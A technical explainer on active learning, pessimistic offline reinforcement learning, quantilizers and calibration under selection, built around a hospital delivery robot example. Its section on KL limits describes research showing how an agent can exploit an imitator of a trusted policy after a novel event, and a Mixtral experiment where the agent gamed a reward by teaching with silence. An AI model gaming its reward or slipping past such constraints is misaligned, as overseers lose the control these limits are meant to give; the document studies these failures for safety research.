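Suppose the hospital's engineers have a list of 10,000 possible trips, each with a route, a time and a load, and can run only 200 of them as tests. They fit the robot's learned model to a few trips picked at random, then use it to score every other trip on the list. They run the trip with the highest score, add its outcome to the training data, refit the model and score the list again. Researchers call the list the pool, the chosen trip a query and the scoring rule an acquisition function.

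Active learning can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026) reviews models that replace computationally intensive quantum calculations in simulations of atoms. In one simulation of lithium, a learner that ran a quantum calculation only when its model was extrapolating needed about 50 extra calculations, and the simulation never failed. A baseline that ran one every 100 steps used 1,500 and still had failures.

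### Three ways to score a query

Uncertainty sampling queries the input whose label the model is least sure of. In its "least confidence" form, the score is

1 − (probability of the likeliest label).

BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, measures how much information a label is expected to carry about the model's parameters θ:

BALD(x) = H[p(y | x)] − average over θ of H[p(y | x, θ)].

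H is entropy, in bits. As in the earlier lift example, the epistemic part of the uncertainty about the label y is the total minus the aleatoric part.

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, argue that information about parameters is often useless for prediction. Their alternative is the expected predictive information gain (EPIG). It measures how much a label would reduce uncertainty about the label y\* of an input x\*, drawn at random from the inputs the model will have to predict:

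EPIG(x) = average over x\* and y of ( H[p(y\* | x\*)] − H[p(y\* | x\*, x, y)] ).

The idea is older than the name. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces it to a 1992 proposal by David MacKay.

The three scores can each rank a different trip highest. Suppose the engineers can test a busy crossing, a basement lift or a ward lift. They know from long experience that the crossing makes the robot late exactly half the time. Each lift is equally likely to be good or bad, independently of the other. The basement lift is on time for 90% of rides if it is good and 20% if it is bad. For the ward lift, the figures are 80% and 30%. All the planned deliveries use the ward lift.

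| Test trip | Predicted chance of being on time | Least confidence | BALD (bits) | EPIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 50% | **0.50** | 0 | 0 |
| Basement lift | 55% | 0.45 | **0.40** | 0 |
| Ward lift | 55% | 0.45 | 0.19 | **0.05** |

Uncertainty sampling picks the crossing, where there is nothing left to learn. BALD picks the basement lift because one ride there reveals the most about the model's parameters. EPIG picks the ward lift, where an on-time ride would raise the forecast for the next ride from 55% to 66% and a late one would lower it to 41%.

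Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that the gap between BALD and EPIG can be arbitrarily large. In their example, the model has to predict a smooth curve between 0 and 1, but the learner takes readings at M, 2M and so on up to M². As M grows, the information gained about the whole curve, which BALD measures, grows without limit, while the information gained about the curve between 0 and 1, which EPIG measures, falls to zero. They also found that models trained on data selected by BALD became less accurate as the pool grew, because a larger pool contains more obscure inputs for BALD to select.

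EPIG works much less well if the learner doesn't rescore the candidates after each choice. In image experiments, *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) found that choosing one image at a time by EPIG beat random selection, but ranking all the images once by EPIG did far worse than random because the top images were too alike. Rescoring doesn't always require retraining. *When, Where, How* (2026) uses a frozen model for tabular data and computes EPIG by adding each candidate, with each possible label, to the examples in the model's input.

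### Drift by design

If a model predicts 5% of the pool badly and its uncertainty scores identify those inputs, an uncertainty-sampling learner will at first query only those inputs. By the earlier definition, its drift is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, almost the maximum. This drift is deliberate, as it was for UCB1, and new labels should again remove the uncertainty that caused it. But UCB1's score also includes the average reward, so it eventually abandons a poor option. Least confidence and BALD have no similar term to return the learner to inputs that matter.

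The training data therefore no longer represent the population. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) examines how this affects the average training loss, which developers usually minimize when they fit a model. This average is biased because the learner oversamples hard inputs, unlike bandit averages, which are biased because earlier rewards affect later sampling.

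If a model has a loss of 1 on each of ten hard trips and 0.1 on each of 90 easy ones, its average loss over the pool of 100 trips is 0.19. A learner that is five times as likely to query any given hard trip as any given easy one has an expected loss of 0.42 on its first query.

Farquhar and colleagues correct this with weights they call LURE, for "levelled unbiased risk estimator". With N inputs in the pool and M queries in total, the m-th query gets the weight

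1 + (N − M) / (N − m) × [ 1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1 ],

where q is the probability with which the learner picked that input from those still unlabelled. For a single query this is just 1/(N × q), the importance weighting described earlier. A hard trip gets a weight of 0.28 and an easy one 1.4, which brings the expected loss back to 0.19. The rest of the formula allows for the fact that the learner never queries the same input twice.

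Favouring hard inputs can make the corrected estimate more precise. If the learner picked each trip with probability proportional to its loss, every first query would give the same weighted loss, 0.19. No learner knows the losses in advance, but a good acquisition function can come closer to those probabilities than random choice does.

The correction requires every unlabelled input to have some chance of selection, and a learner that always picks the highest-scoring input doesn't meet this requirement. The usual fix is to pick inputs at random, with higher-scoring inputs more likely to be picked. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses this kind of random selection in an experiment with safety constraints, which a later section covers.

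### Why removing the bias can hurt

Farquhar and colleagues found that training with the weights reduced linear regression's error on new data. A straight line can't pass through every point, so too many unusual points will tilt it away from the typical ones.

The result was different for neural networks. One experiment used a Bayesian network with about 80,000 parameters, trained on images of handwritten digits. The corrective weights removed the bias without increasing the variance of the loss estimate, yet the resulting model did slightly worse on test data. In three other settings, including one with images of clothing, the corrected models did slightly worse or about the same.

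They explain this through overfitting. A flexible network fits its training data better than new data, which makes its training loss too low, while active selection makes it too high. These errors partly cancel, so removing only one can leave a larger total error. Their measurements support this explanation. The two biases had opposite signs and similar sizes on the digits, while overfitting was small in linear regression. On the clothing images, overfitting was much larger than the selection bias, so removing the selection bias could make little difference.

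This objection doesn't apply when someone uses active sampling only to evaluate a finished model, because there is no training and so no overfitting to offset. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the weights for that purpose. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) reports a newer method whose 90% intervals were narrower than LURE's and reached their stated coverage at least as quickly.

### Queries wasted on noise

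Suppose the engineers run 1,000 more tests at the crossing. The robot is still late half the time, the least-confidence score is still 0.50, and uncertainty sampling still ranks the crossing above either lift. A rule against repeating a query doesn't help if the pool contains thousands of similar trips. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after an imagined agent that seeks surprises and gets stuck in front of a television showing static.

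BALD gives the crossing a score of zero only because the model correctly treats the delays there as random. If the model instead assumed that each minute of the day had a fixed outcome at the crossing, always on time or always late, and that it hadn't yet learned which, BALD would assign a full bit to every untested minute, compared with 0.40 for the basement lift. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the learner could spend all 200 test trips at the crossing and learn nothing useful. EPIG would still choose the ward lift, since results at the crossing don't help predict outcomes at the lift. If the planned deliveries also used the crossing, EPIG could make the same mistake as BALD.

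In practice, developers often separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty only roughly. Many estimate the epistemic part by training several models and measuring how much their predictions differ. Chepkasov and colleagues report that, in several recent comparisons, this difference correlated only weakly and unreliably with the true error.

### Confident errors that no query finds

The opposite failure occurs when a model is wrong but sure of itself. Suppose the engineers assume that the robot is on time for loads below some cut-off weight and late for heavier ones, with no exceptions. The truth is more complicated:

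| Load | Share of trips | Actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 kg | 45% | On time |
| 10–20 kg | 6% | Late, because of an awkward crate |
| 20–25 kg | 3% | On time |
| Over 25 kg | 46% | Late |

The best cut-off is 10 kg, which misclassifies 3% of trips. The learner starts with two labels, an on-time trip at 5 kg and a late one at 40 kg. It is least certain halfway between them, so it queries a load of 22.5 kg, which arrives on time. Under the engineers' assumption, every lighter load is on time too. The learner keeps halving the gap, and after ten queries it has placed the cut-off within about 35 grams of 25 kg.

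This cut-off is wrong for 6% of trips, twice the minimum. Loads of 10–20 kg never arrive on time, but the model is certain that they do, so it won't query one. Fifty trips picked at random would have had a 95% chance of including at least one such load. Reweighting can't correct this, because these loads had no chance of being selected.

*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) analyses how a wrong model class and unrepresentative queries together affect a model's error. Let B be the largest error of the best model in the class, and let C be the largest ratio of an input's density in deployment to its density in the training data. The paper's bound on the expected squared error contains the term C × B². If loads of 10–20 kg made up 6% of real trips but only 0.1% of the training data, C would be at least 60.

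Tang and colleagues also find that errors due to limited data can partly offset the model's built-in error when the two point in opposite directions. They therefore score each query on whether it is informative, representative and likely to produce such offsetting errors. In their experiments, this worked better than scoring only on informativeness, representativeness or both.

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) found a similar pattern when learning simulated moral preferences from pairwise choices. The further the true preferences were from anything the model could represent, the worse active querying did relative to random questions.

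### Calibration on queried points

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare an active learner's calibration on the points it queries with its calibration on random points from the same pool. Researchers could do this simply by also labeling a random batch in each round and recording the model's forecasts for both batches before refitting. They would probably have to combine results from many rounds, because an expected calibration error computed from a few labels is mostly noise.

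It isn't obvious whether a model would be underconfident or overconfident on the inputs it queries. Picking the inputs with the highest uncertainty scores favours those whose uncertainty the model overestimates, as in the optimizer's curse, which would make it underconfident. But queries also tend to be unlike the training data, and models are often overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

The closest measurement is for an optimizer rather than an active learner. In *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a design meets a requirement, such as minimum water pressure in a pipe network. They added a safety margin that covered the model's error for about 90% of random designs. An optimizer then searched for the cheapest design predicted to meet the requirement with that margin included. In the worst case,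 the margin covered the error for only 17% of the designs the optimizer returned. Coverage might be higher or lower for an active learner, which selects for uncertainty instead of low cost.

In *When Active Learning Fails*, Dale, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on materials without fluorine, then let them query a pool of materials that contained it. For one property, the average error rose from 0.036 electronvolts per atom on fluorine-free materials to 1.091 on the fluorine compounds. Recalibrating the uncertainty estimates on fluorine-free materials sometimes improved calibration on the fluorine compounds and sometimes made it worse. Querying the most uncertain compounds was no better than choosing at random until the learner had used about 20% of the pool, or about 50% with one type of uncertainty estimate.

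Active querying doesn't seem to ruin calibration on typical inputs. *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu, 2025) measured expected calibration error (ECE) on ordinary test images over ten runs. In the last round on handwritten digits, ECE was 0.058 with random queries, 0.033 with least confidence and 0.031 with BALD. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the figures were 0.287, 0.278 and 0.272. Some of the improvement may reflect higher accuracy. But a quarter of the way through, least confidence had a slightly higher ECE than random querying on three of the four datasets in the same table.

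The training method also affects calibration. In *Train Smarter, Not Harder* (2026), expected calibration error (ECE) on validation data averaged 5.1% over the last five rounds with full retraining, but 8.0% and 10.2% with two versions of a hybrid scheme that classified equally well.

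## Penalties and limits that keep an agent near what it knows

A bandit agent that overrates an action soon takes it and discovers the mistake, but an agent that learns only from old records can't. For example, a hospital might give the engineers a log of past trips but forbid them to let a half-trained robot drive around patients, so they must produce a finished policy from the log alone. Researchers call this offline reinforcement learning.

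*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) traces the losses in this setting to two main causes. The log may contain little data on the best policy, and no method can make up for what is missing. The log may also contain a poor action that someone tried once with a lucky result, and an agent that ranks actions by their average reward may then choose it. Pessimism turns the bandit agent's exploration bonus into a penalty, which is meant to remove the second loss.

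### Subtracting the model's error from the reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, apply this idea to planning inside a learned model. They fit several neural networks to the log, generate short imagined trips from logged states, and train a policy on those trips with a modified reward:

penalized reward = predicted reward − λ × u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) is an estimate of the model's error for action a in state s, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

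If the model predicts the wrong next state in an imagined step, its estimate of the policy's value is off by the difference in future reward between the predicted state and the real one. Adding up these differences over all the steps gives the whole gap between the policy's value in the model and its value in reality. If u is never smaller than the model's true error and λ is large enough, the penalty at each step is at least as large as the difference at that step, so the policy's penalized value is never higher than its real value.

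Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and the effective horizon is 100 steps. When error is measured by total variation distance, the theory gives λ = 99. An error of 0.01 then reduces the reward by 0.99, nearly the maximum for one step. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot can drive through the glass partition, the error is 1 and the penalty is 99, which cancels everything the robot could earn afterwards.

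In practice, nobody has an error estimate that is guaranteed to be large enough. Yu and colleagues use the largest standard deviation that any of their networks predicts for the next state, which they acknowledge has no theoretical guarantee, and they tune λ by hand. This estimate also penalizes randomness that the robot already understands, such as the delays at a busy crossing.

### Stopping at the edge of the data

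Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a hard limit instead. Their method labels each combination of state and action "known" if it can guarantee that the model's error there is small, and "unknown" otherwise. It then alters the model so that every unknown combination leads to an extra state called HALT, which the robot can never leave and where it receives a large negative reward at every step. The method then plans in the altered model as usual.

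If a good route includes three uncertain steps, MOPO subtracts a penalty for each but may still choose the route. MOReL treats the route as ending at the first uncertain step.

The reward in HALT has to be low enough to deter the robot from entering it. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar construction in which the imagined trip ends with no further reward. That would deter a robot that earns something at every step, but a robot that loses a minute at every step would have an incentive to end the trip early.

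Kidambi and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and perfect planning, the loss compared with the best policy depends on how soon the best policy would take an unknown action. With an effective horizon of 100 steps, an unknown action has a weight of 0.90 if it comes after ten steps and less than 0.01 if it comes after 500. They also show that, in the worst case, no offline method can improve on this guarantee by more than a logarithmic factor.

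The practical version trains four networks and treats an action as unknown if the largest distance between any two of their predictions exceeds a threshold. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that the HALT state does not appear in the published code, so the benchmark results are not a clean test of the method as described.

### Why the data need to cover only good policies

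Jin and colleagues' guarantee requires an error margin for every action, wide enough that all the margins contain the true values at once with high probability. The agent subtracts each action's margin from its estimate and takes the action with the highest result. In a bandit problem, if a is the action it takes and b is the best action, then

true value of a ≥ estimate of a − margin of a ≥ estimate of b − margin of b ≥ true value of b − 2 × margin of b.

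The margin of a no longer appears. If the corridor is the best route and the robot knows its travel time to within 0.1 minutes, the robot loses at most 0.2 minutes, even if the log also contains a thousand routes that someone drove only once. If the best route is instead the lift, with a margin of two minutes, the robot could lose up to four minutes.

For longer tasks, Jin and colleagues add up the margins along the path that the best policy would follow. The log has to cover good policies but not bad ones, because pessimism keeps the agent from choosing a bad policy that looks good by luck. If the log covers the best policy well, the bound on the loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of logged trips.

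### The ten-route example under pessimism

In the ten-route example, a pessimistic robot ranks routes by posterior mean minus two posterior standard deviations, the same amounts that the optimistic rule added. It picks the poorly known route about once in 100,000 choices, compared with once in 50 when it ranks by posterior mean alone.

This caution adds almost no time to a single trip. The chosen route still saves about 0.73 minutes on average, because the robot rarely picked the poorly known route even without the extra caution. But in one case in ten that route is the best, and it beats the best of the other nine by an average of 0.27 minutes. In those cases, a pessimistic robot would lose at least that much, on average, on every trip and never learn that the route was faster.

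As before, if the robot wrongly treats every error as 0.1, all ten penalties are equal, so it goes back to picking the poorly known route 26% of the time. When it does, its supposedly cautious score for that route averages about 1.10 minutes, but the route saves only 0.27 minutes.

A search can also favor options whose uncertainty is mistakenly underestimated. Suppose the robot has nine well-known routes and 1,000 poorly known ones. It judges the error correctly for 990 of the poorly known routes but treats the other ten as well known. Although those ten are only 1% of the options, the pessimistic robot picks one of them about 92% of the time. The chosen route typically has a score of about 1.5 minutes but saves less than 0.4. Pessimism keeps the robot from drifting toward routes it knows to be uncertain, but not toward routes whose uncertainty it underestimates.

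Ensembles can make this kind of mistake because their members learn from the same data. If no logged trip went near the glass partition and the camera sees through it, all four networks may predict open floor. Their disagreement would then be close to zero, and MOReL would label the false shortcut "known".

### What pessimism costs in practice

Yu and colleagues compared MOPO with MBPO, the same kind of planner without the penalty, on 12 datasets from simulated walking and running robots. Scores run from about 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert. The penalty raised the average score on 11 of the 12. The exception was a one-legged hopper whose data included expert behaviour. On that dataset, MOPO scored 23.7, MBPO scored 56.0, and copying the actions in the data scored 111.9. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also notes that MOPO often fails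 to reach expert level even when the dataset contains expert behaviour.

A penalized agent can still go beyond the behavior in its data. In another test, the data came from a simulated cheetah learning to run, and the new task also rewarded jumping. The best logged episode scored 1,809 under the new reward, while MOPO scored 4,017 and the unpenalized planner 2,971.

The quality of the data matters, as the theory predicts. Kidambi and colleagues trained MOReL on logs of equal size from a partly trained policy and from a random one. With the partly trained policy's logs, MOReL scored 3,642 on the hopper and 3,663 on a four-legged robot, compared with 2,354 and 1,001 with the random policy's logs. In these experiments, a policy's value in the pessimistic model never rose far above its real value, whereas a planner without pessimism often got worse after a few hundred rounds of optimization.

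There seem to be few recent measurements of how well ensemble disagreement tracks a learned model's real error, apart from the weak correlation that Chepkasov and colleagues reported for simulations of atoms. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) extends MOPO to real robots and penalizes epistemic uncertainty, but a working robot doesn't show that the uncertainty estimate is accurate everywhere a search might reach.

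Pessimism has another drawback if the agent also collects new data, because the agent mostly visits places that the model already predicts well. Chen and colleagues therefore train two policies to imitate an expert. The main policy is penalized for uncertainty, while the explorer is rewarded for it. The explorer's reward is scaled by how well the main policy could return to expert-like behaviour afterwards. The explorer controls 150 of the 500 steps in a full training episode and is not used after training. Chen and colleagues report consistent gains in simulated movement, navigation and manipulation.

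### Planning for the worst credible model

The penalties described so far depend on a numerical estimate of error. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, instead consider an idealized agent with a posterior over many complete models of the world. The agent takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

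Suppose the robot has three models of the lift:

| Model | Probability | Value of taking the lift | Value of taking the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lift is fast | 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The lift is slow | 6% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| The lift will fall | 4% | 0 | 0.6 |

With β = 0.95, the set needs only the first two models. The lift is worth at least 0.7 in both, so the robot takes it. With β = 0.97, the set also includes the third model, and the robot takes the corridor. If the robot instead maximized the average over all three models, it would take the lift, which averages about 0.85.

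Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it has a mentor, as the Mentee agent described earlier does. The mentor may be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its posterior, and calculates the reward the mentor would earn. It hands control to the mentor if that reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero, meaning that no policy guarantees any reward.

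In the long run, the agent has the same guarantees as Mentee on reward and on how rarely it hands over control. Cohen and Hutter's main safety result covers any event that has never happened and is simple enough for the agent's models to detect, even if nobody specified the event in advance. As β approaches 1, the probability that the agent itself ever causes the event for the first time goes to zero.

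The proof pairs the true model with a twin that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before the event can distinguish the two, so the twin's probability stays a fixed fraction of the true model's. If β is high enough, the twin stays in the credible set, and any action that would cause the event has a worst-case value of zero.

The required β can be very close to 1. If the true model has a prior probability of 1% and the twin has 0.1%, the bound guarantees 99% safety only when β is at least 0.99999. The agent also assigns no value to beneficial events that have never happened, and it needs a mentor who avoids disasters. Its performance guarantees don't cover how long learning takes, and nobody can compute its decisions except with very simple sets of models.

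The agent can still improve on its mentor. In one example, a mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads earns a reward of 1 and tails only 0.5. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

Pessimism doesn't have to be all or nothing. Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016), in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, value an action as

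(1/b) × log(average of exp(b × value in each model)),

where the average is over the agent's posterior. If an action is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, the result is 0 as b approaches zero, −0.43 when b is −1, and close to −1 when b is very negative. Positive values of b give optimism. The same method also limits how far the agent's policy can move from a prior policy.

### Limits on distance from a trusted policy

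An agent can stay close to a trusted policy without estimating where its model is wrong. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a simple version of this approach, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of an agent that is told to win money on the stock market and does not consider whether it will cause a crash.

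A 10% quantilizer ranks the trusted policy's possible actions by estimated value and picks at random from the top 10%, in proportion to how often the trusted policy would take them. No action becomes more than ten times as likely as under the trusted policy, so the expected harm is at most ten times as high.

In the earlier planning example, one plan in a thousand went through the glass, and a full search always picked such a plan. If the trusted policy picks plans at random, a 10% quantilizer goes through the glass only 1% of the time. But it also gives up most of the gain when one plan really is the best. The limit has to apply to the whole plan, because quantilizing ten choices separately at 10% each could make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely as it is under the trusted policy.

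*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent that sees false rewards in some states. The agent visits every state, then settles in a random one whose observed reward is above a cut-off. If at most 1% of states are corrupt and rewards run from 0 to 1, a cut-off of 0.9 gives the paper's tightest bound on the agent's loss. This bound approaches zero as the share of corrupt states does.

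Developers who train a chatbot against a reward model commonly penalize its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. A 10% quantilizer's divergence from the trusted policy is log 10, or 2.3 nats. If the trusted policy never takes an action, any policy that might take it has infinite divergence, so a KL limit rules the action out.

Total variation distance would be a worse choice. A limit of 0.01 lets the agent move 1% of its probability to any action, even one the trusted policy never takes. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that under such a limit, only the actions with the highest expected reward become more likely.

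### When the trusted policy is only a prediction

Cohen and colleagues focus mainly on what happens when developers replace the trusted policy with a model that imitates it. Suppose the engineers never drive the robot down the stairs, but a model of their driving assigns the stairs a probability of one in a thousand. With a KL budget of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, the robot can take the stairs every time and stay within its limit relative to the model, even though its KL divergence from the engineers' actual driving is infinite.

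A good imitator has to leave some probability on such actions, since it can't be sure what people would do in a new situation. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal Bayesian imitator that favours simple explanations. One explanation of the engineers' behaviour is that they drive normally until some event that has never happened, such as a power cut, and then do whatever earns the most reward. This fits every past trip as well as the explanation that they always drive normally, so past data can't lower its probability relative to that one. If it takes 20 extra bits to describe, it stays about a millionth as probable. After the power cut, the agent can follow this reward-maximizing policy permanently with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats.

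The safety proof for the pessimistic agent also used an explanation that differs only after a new event, but there it made the agent avoid the event, and here it lets the agent exploit it. More data helps the imitator only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this protection grows extremely slowly.

They looked for a similar effect in the language model Mixtral. Their agent wrote a teacher's side of a conversation, and its reward was how positive another model rated the student's replies. Mixtral played the student and also served as the policy that the agent had to stay near. When its total KL divergence from that policy was limited to 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the scoring model rated as neutral, for half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few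 replies, because once both sides had been silent for a while, Mixtral predicted more silence.

An agent with a budget of 10 nats did much the same, though less consistently. That budget is normally enough to make a behaviour routine if it occurred in one conversation in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers are silent even that often. Another language model, comparing transcripts, preferred the original model's teaching to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as common. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend that developers track the total divergence rather than the average per token.

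The experiment supports only part of the theory, by showing that an agent can steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely show while incurring only a small penalty. The theorem concerns behaviour that is simple to describe because it maximizes reward, but silence is simple in itself. The agent also taught badly rather than causing a catastrophe.

Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any credible model of the trusted policy assigns to it. Suppose three models of the engineers give these probabilities:

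| Route | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Lift | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Stairs | 0 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.849, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.151. If the true description of the engineers is among the credible models, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the engineers. The agent can never take the stairs, even though two of the three models allow it.

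Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large language model. An ensemble might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend using one where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility.

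## Whether calibration on typical inputs carries over to chosen ones

Developers usually check a model's calibration on a random sample of cases, but an agent acts on cases that a search or policy has picked. Somani and colleagues studied calibration in an advertising system and derived an exact formula for how much this selection changes the error.

### The selection identity

Take all the cases to which the model gives the same score s. Let Y be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let R = Y − s be the error, so a negative average error means overconfidence. Let A be 1 for the cases the system selects and 0 for the rest, and let π be the fraction it selects.

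Unselected cases add nothing to the average of R × A, so that average equals π times the mean error among the selected cases. By definition, the covariance of R and A is the average of R × A minus π times the mean error of all the cases. Combining the two and dividing by π gives

mean error among selected cases = mean error before selection + covariance(R, A) / π.

Suppose the hospital robot's planner has 1,000 candidate routes, and the learned model gives each a 90% chance of arriving on time. Of these, 900 would be on time and 100 late, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Exactly 50 routes, all of them late, go through a door that the building map shows as open but that staff keep locked. The model's forecast doesn't take doors into account. The planner favors short routes, and the door makes a route look short, so it picks 60 routes that include all 50 with the door. Only the other ten,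 or 17% of the 60, arrive on time.

In the formula, each punctual pick has an error of 0.1 and each late pick has an error of −0.9. The average of R × A is (10 × 0.1 − 50 × 0.9) / 1,000 = −0.044. This is also the covariance, because the mean error before selection is zero. Dividing it by 0.06 gives −0.73, which is the whole drop from 90% to 17%.

There is a limit to the damage, because a search can't pick more failures than exist:

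failure rate among selected cases ≤ overall failure rate / fraction selected.

Here the limit is 0.1 / 0.06, which is above 1, so all 60 picks could have failed. If the planner had picked 200 routes, at most half could have failed. The quantilizer's tenfold limit on expected harm follows from the same reasoning.

This limit does not depend on calibration. If a search keeps one candidate in 1,000, the limit guarantees a failure rate below 1% only if fewer than one in 100,000 of all candidates fail. The glass partition example reaches the limit exactly. One plan in 1,000 went through the glass, so if all the others work, a model that gives every plan a 99.9% chance of working is perfectly calibrated, even though every plan the planner picks fails.

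### When calibration survives

A calibrated score stays calibrated after selection exactly when the covariance is zero at every score. Somani and colleagues identify two common ways for this to happen:

- The selection depends only on the score, plus randomness that has nothing to do with the outcome. Cases with the same score then have the same chance of selection whether they succeed or fail.
- The score is the true probability of success given everything the selector knows. The errors then average zero for each combination of facts the selector could use, so no choice based on those facts can favour failures.

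The planner met neither condition, because it used the door and the score did not. A Bayesian agent with the right prior and error sizes meets the second condition, so ranking options by its posterior means avoids the optimizer's curse.

When a system picks the highest-scoring of several answers to the same question, that answer can be less likely to be right than a single answer with the same score. In *StartLux-Decision*, Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) trained models that output probabilities for decisions such as whether another model's answer is right. When one of these models gave a single answer 80–90% confidence, the answer was right 92% of the time. When the answer was the highest-scoring of 32, it was right 78% of the time at the same confidence.

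This is likely because the other answers' scores indicate how hard the question is. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. Half the answers to each kind score 0.8, and the rest score higher on easy questions and lower on hard ones. Answers that score 0.8 are right 95% of the time on easy questions and 65% on hard ones, so 80% of them are right overall and the score is calibrated. If the system picks the best-scoring of five answers, the winner on an easy question scores 0.8 only if all five do, which happens once in 32 times. On a hard question, the winner scores 0.8 if any of the five does, which happens 31 times in 32. Nearly all the winners that score 0.8 therefore come from hard questions, and only 66% of them are right.

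Zhuang and colleagues corrected the problem by including information about the selection when they recalibrated. Confidence then differed from accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points in all 184 settings they tested.

### Filtering in an advertising system

Somani and colleagues measured the effect of selection in a large commercial system that places ads beside search results. A model estimates the probability that an ad is relevant to a search, other components filter the ads, and those that remain enter an auction. The labels record relevance under a fixed rubric whether or not anyone sees the ad, so the researchers could measure calibration at every stage. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

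| Stage | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | 156 | 185 |
| After filtering | 784 | 809 |
| After filtering, with refitted scores | 314 | 234 |
| Ads shown | 633 | 711 |
| Ads shown, with refitted scores | 233 | 143 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) rose four- to fivefold during filtering, although the model did not change. Among the highest-scoring ads, the share that were relevant was 6 to 24 percentage points below the forecast.

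To find the cause, they sorted the scores into bins. Write p for a bin's share of the candidates and r for its mean error before filtering, and p′ and r′ for the same quantities afterwards. Then

mean error after filtering = Σ p·r + Σ (p′ − p)·r + Σ p′·(r′ − r).

The three sums measure the error the model already had, the effect of a changed mix of scores, and the effect of keeping candidates that were worse than average for their score. In region 1 they were +0.1, +0.2 and −7.5 percentage points, and in region 2 they were −0.8, −0.1 and −7.0. Nearly all the error therefore arose among candidates with similar scores, so recalibrating the model's original output could not have removed it. The sums describe the average error, which can be small when large errors in different bins cancel.

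To correct this, Somani and colleagues refitted the scores on the candidates that survive. They used about 500,000 labelled survivors from an earlier week to fit an increasing curve that converts old scores into new ones. In a 20-day randomized test, this cut the ECE before the auction by 60% and 71%. The system showed ads less often, mainly because it used the corrected scores to exclude irrelevant ones, but people clicked on ads at a higher rate and revenue did not change significantly.

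Two replays on public data, one from a video service and one from online advertising, suggest that the size of the effect depends heavily on what information the selector has. In each, Somani and colleagues calibrated a forecast of clicks and then used a second model to select 10% of the cases. When both models used the same features, the average error moved by 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points. When the second model also had features withheld from the first, the shift reached 6.8 and 7.7 points on the advertising data but stayed below 0.9 on the video data. The direction of the shift could also be hard to predict. On the video data, the error moved the same way whether they kept the cases the second model ranked highest or those it ranked lowest.

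Refitting on selected cases can also leave a system accepting very few answers. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) tested verifiers that accept or reject a language model's reasoning, using small calibration sets of 74 and 122 problems. With a threshold set on unselected answers, one verifier's error rate rose from 0.87 to 1.52 times its target as the number of candidates grew. Setting the threshold on selected answers restored the guarantee on the error rate, but with 32 candidates, the system then accepted at most 0.5% of answers on average in three of the four main settings.

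### Why agents are harder than filters

An ad exists whether or not a filter keeps it, so researchers can label a sample of the candidates at each stage. An agent often composes a plan nobody has proposed before, which leaves no labelled cases to refit on or reweight. It may also revise its next attempt after seeing how a verifier scored the last one. *Calibrate What You SHIP* (2026) handles this problem in image generation by running the complete policy on held-out prompts and measuring the error of the images it releases. This is practical for images, where a bad test result does no harm, but not for a robot that might crash during the test.

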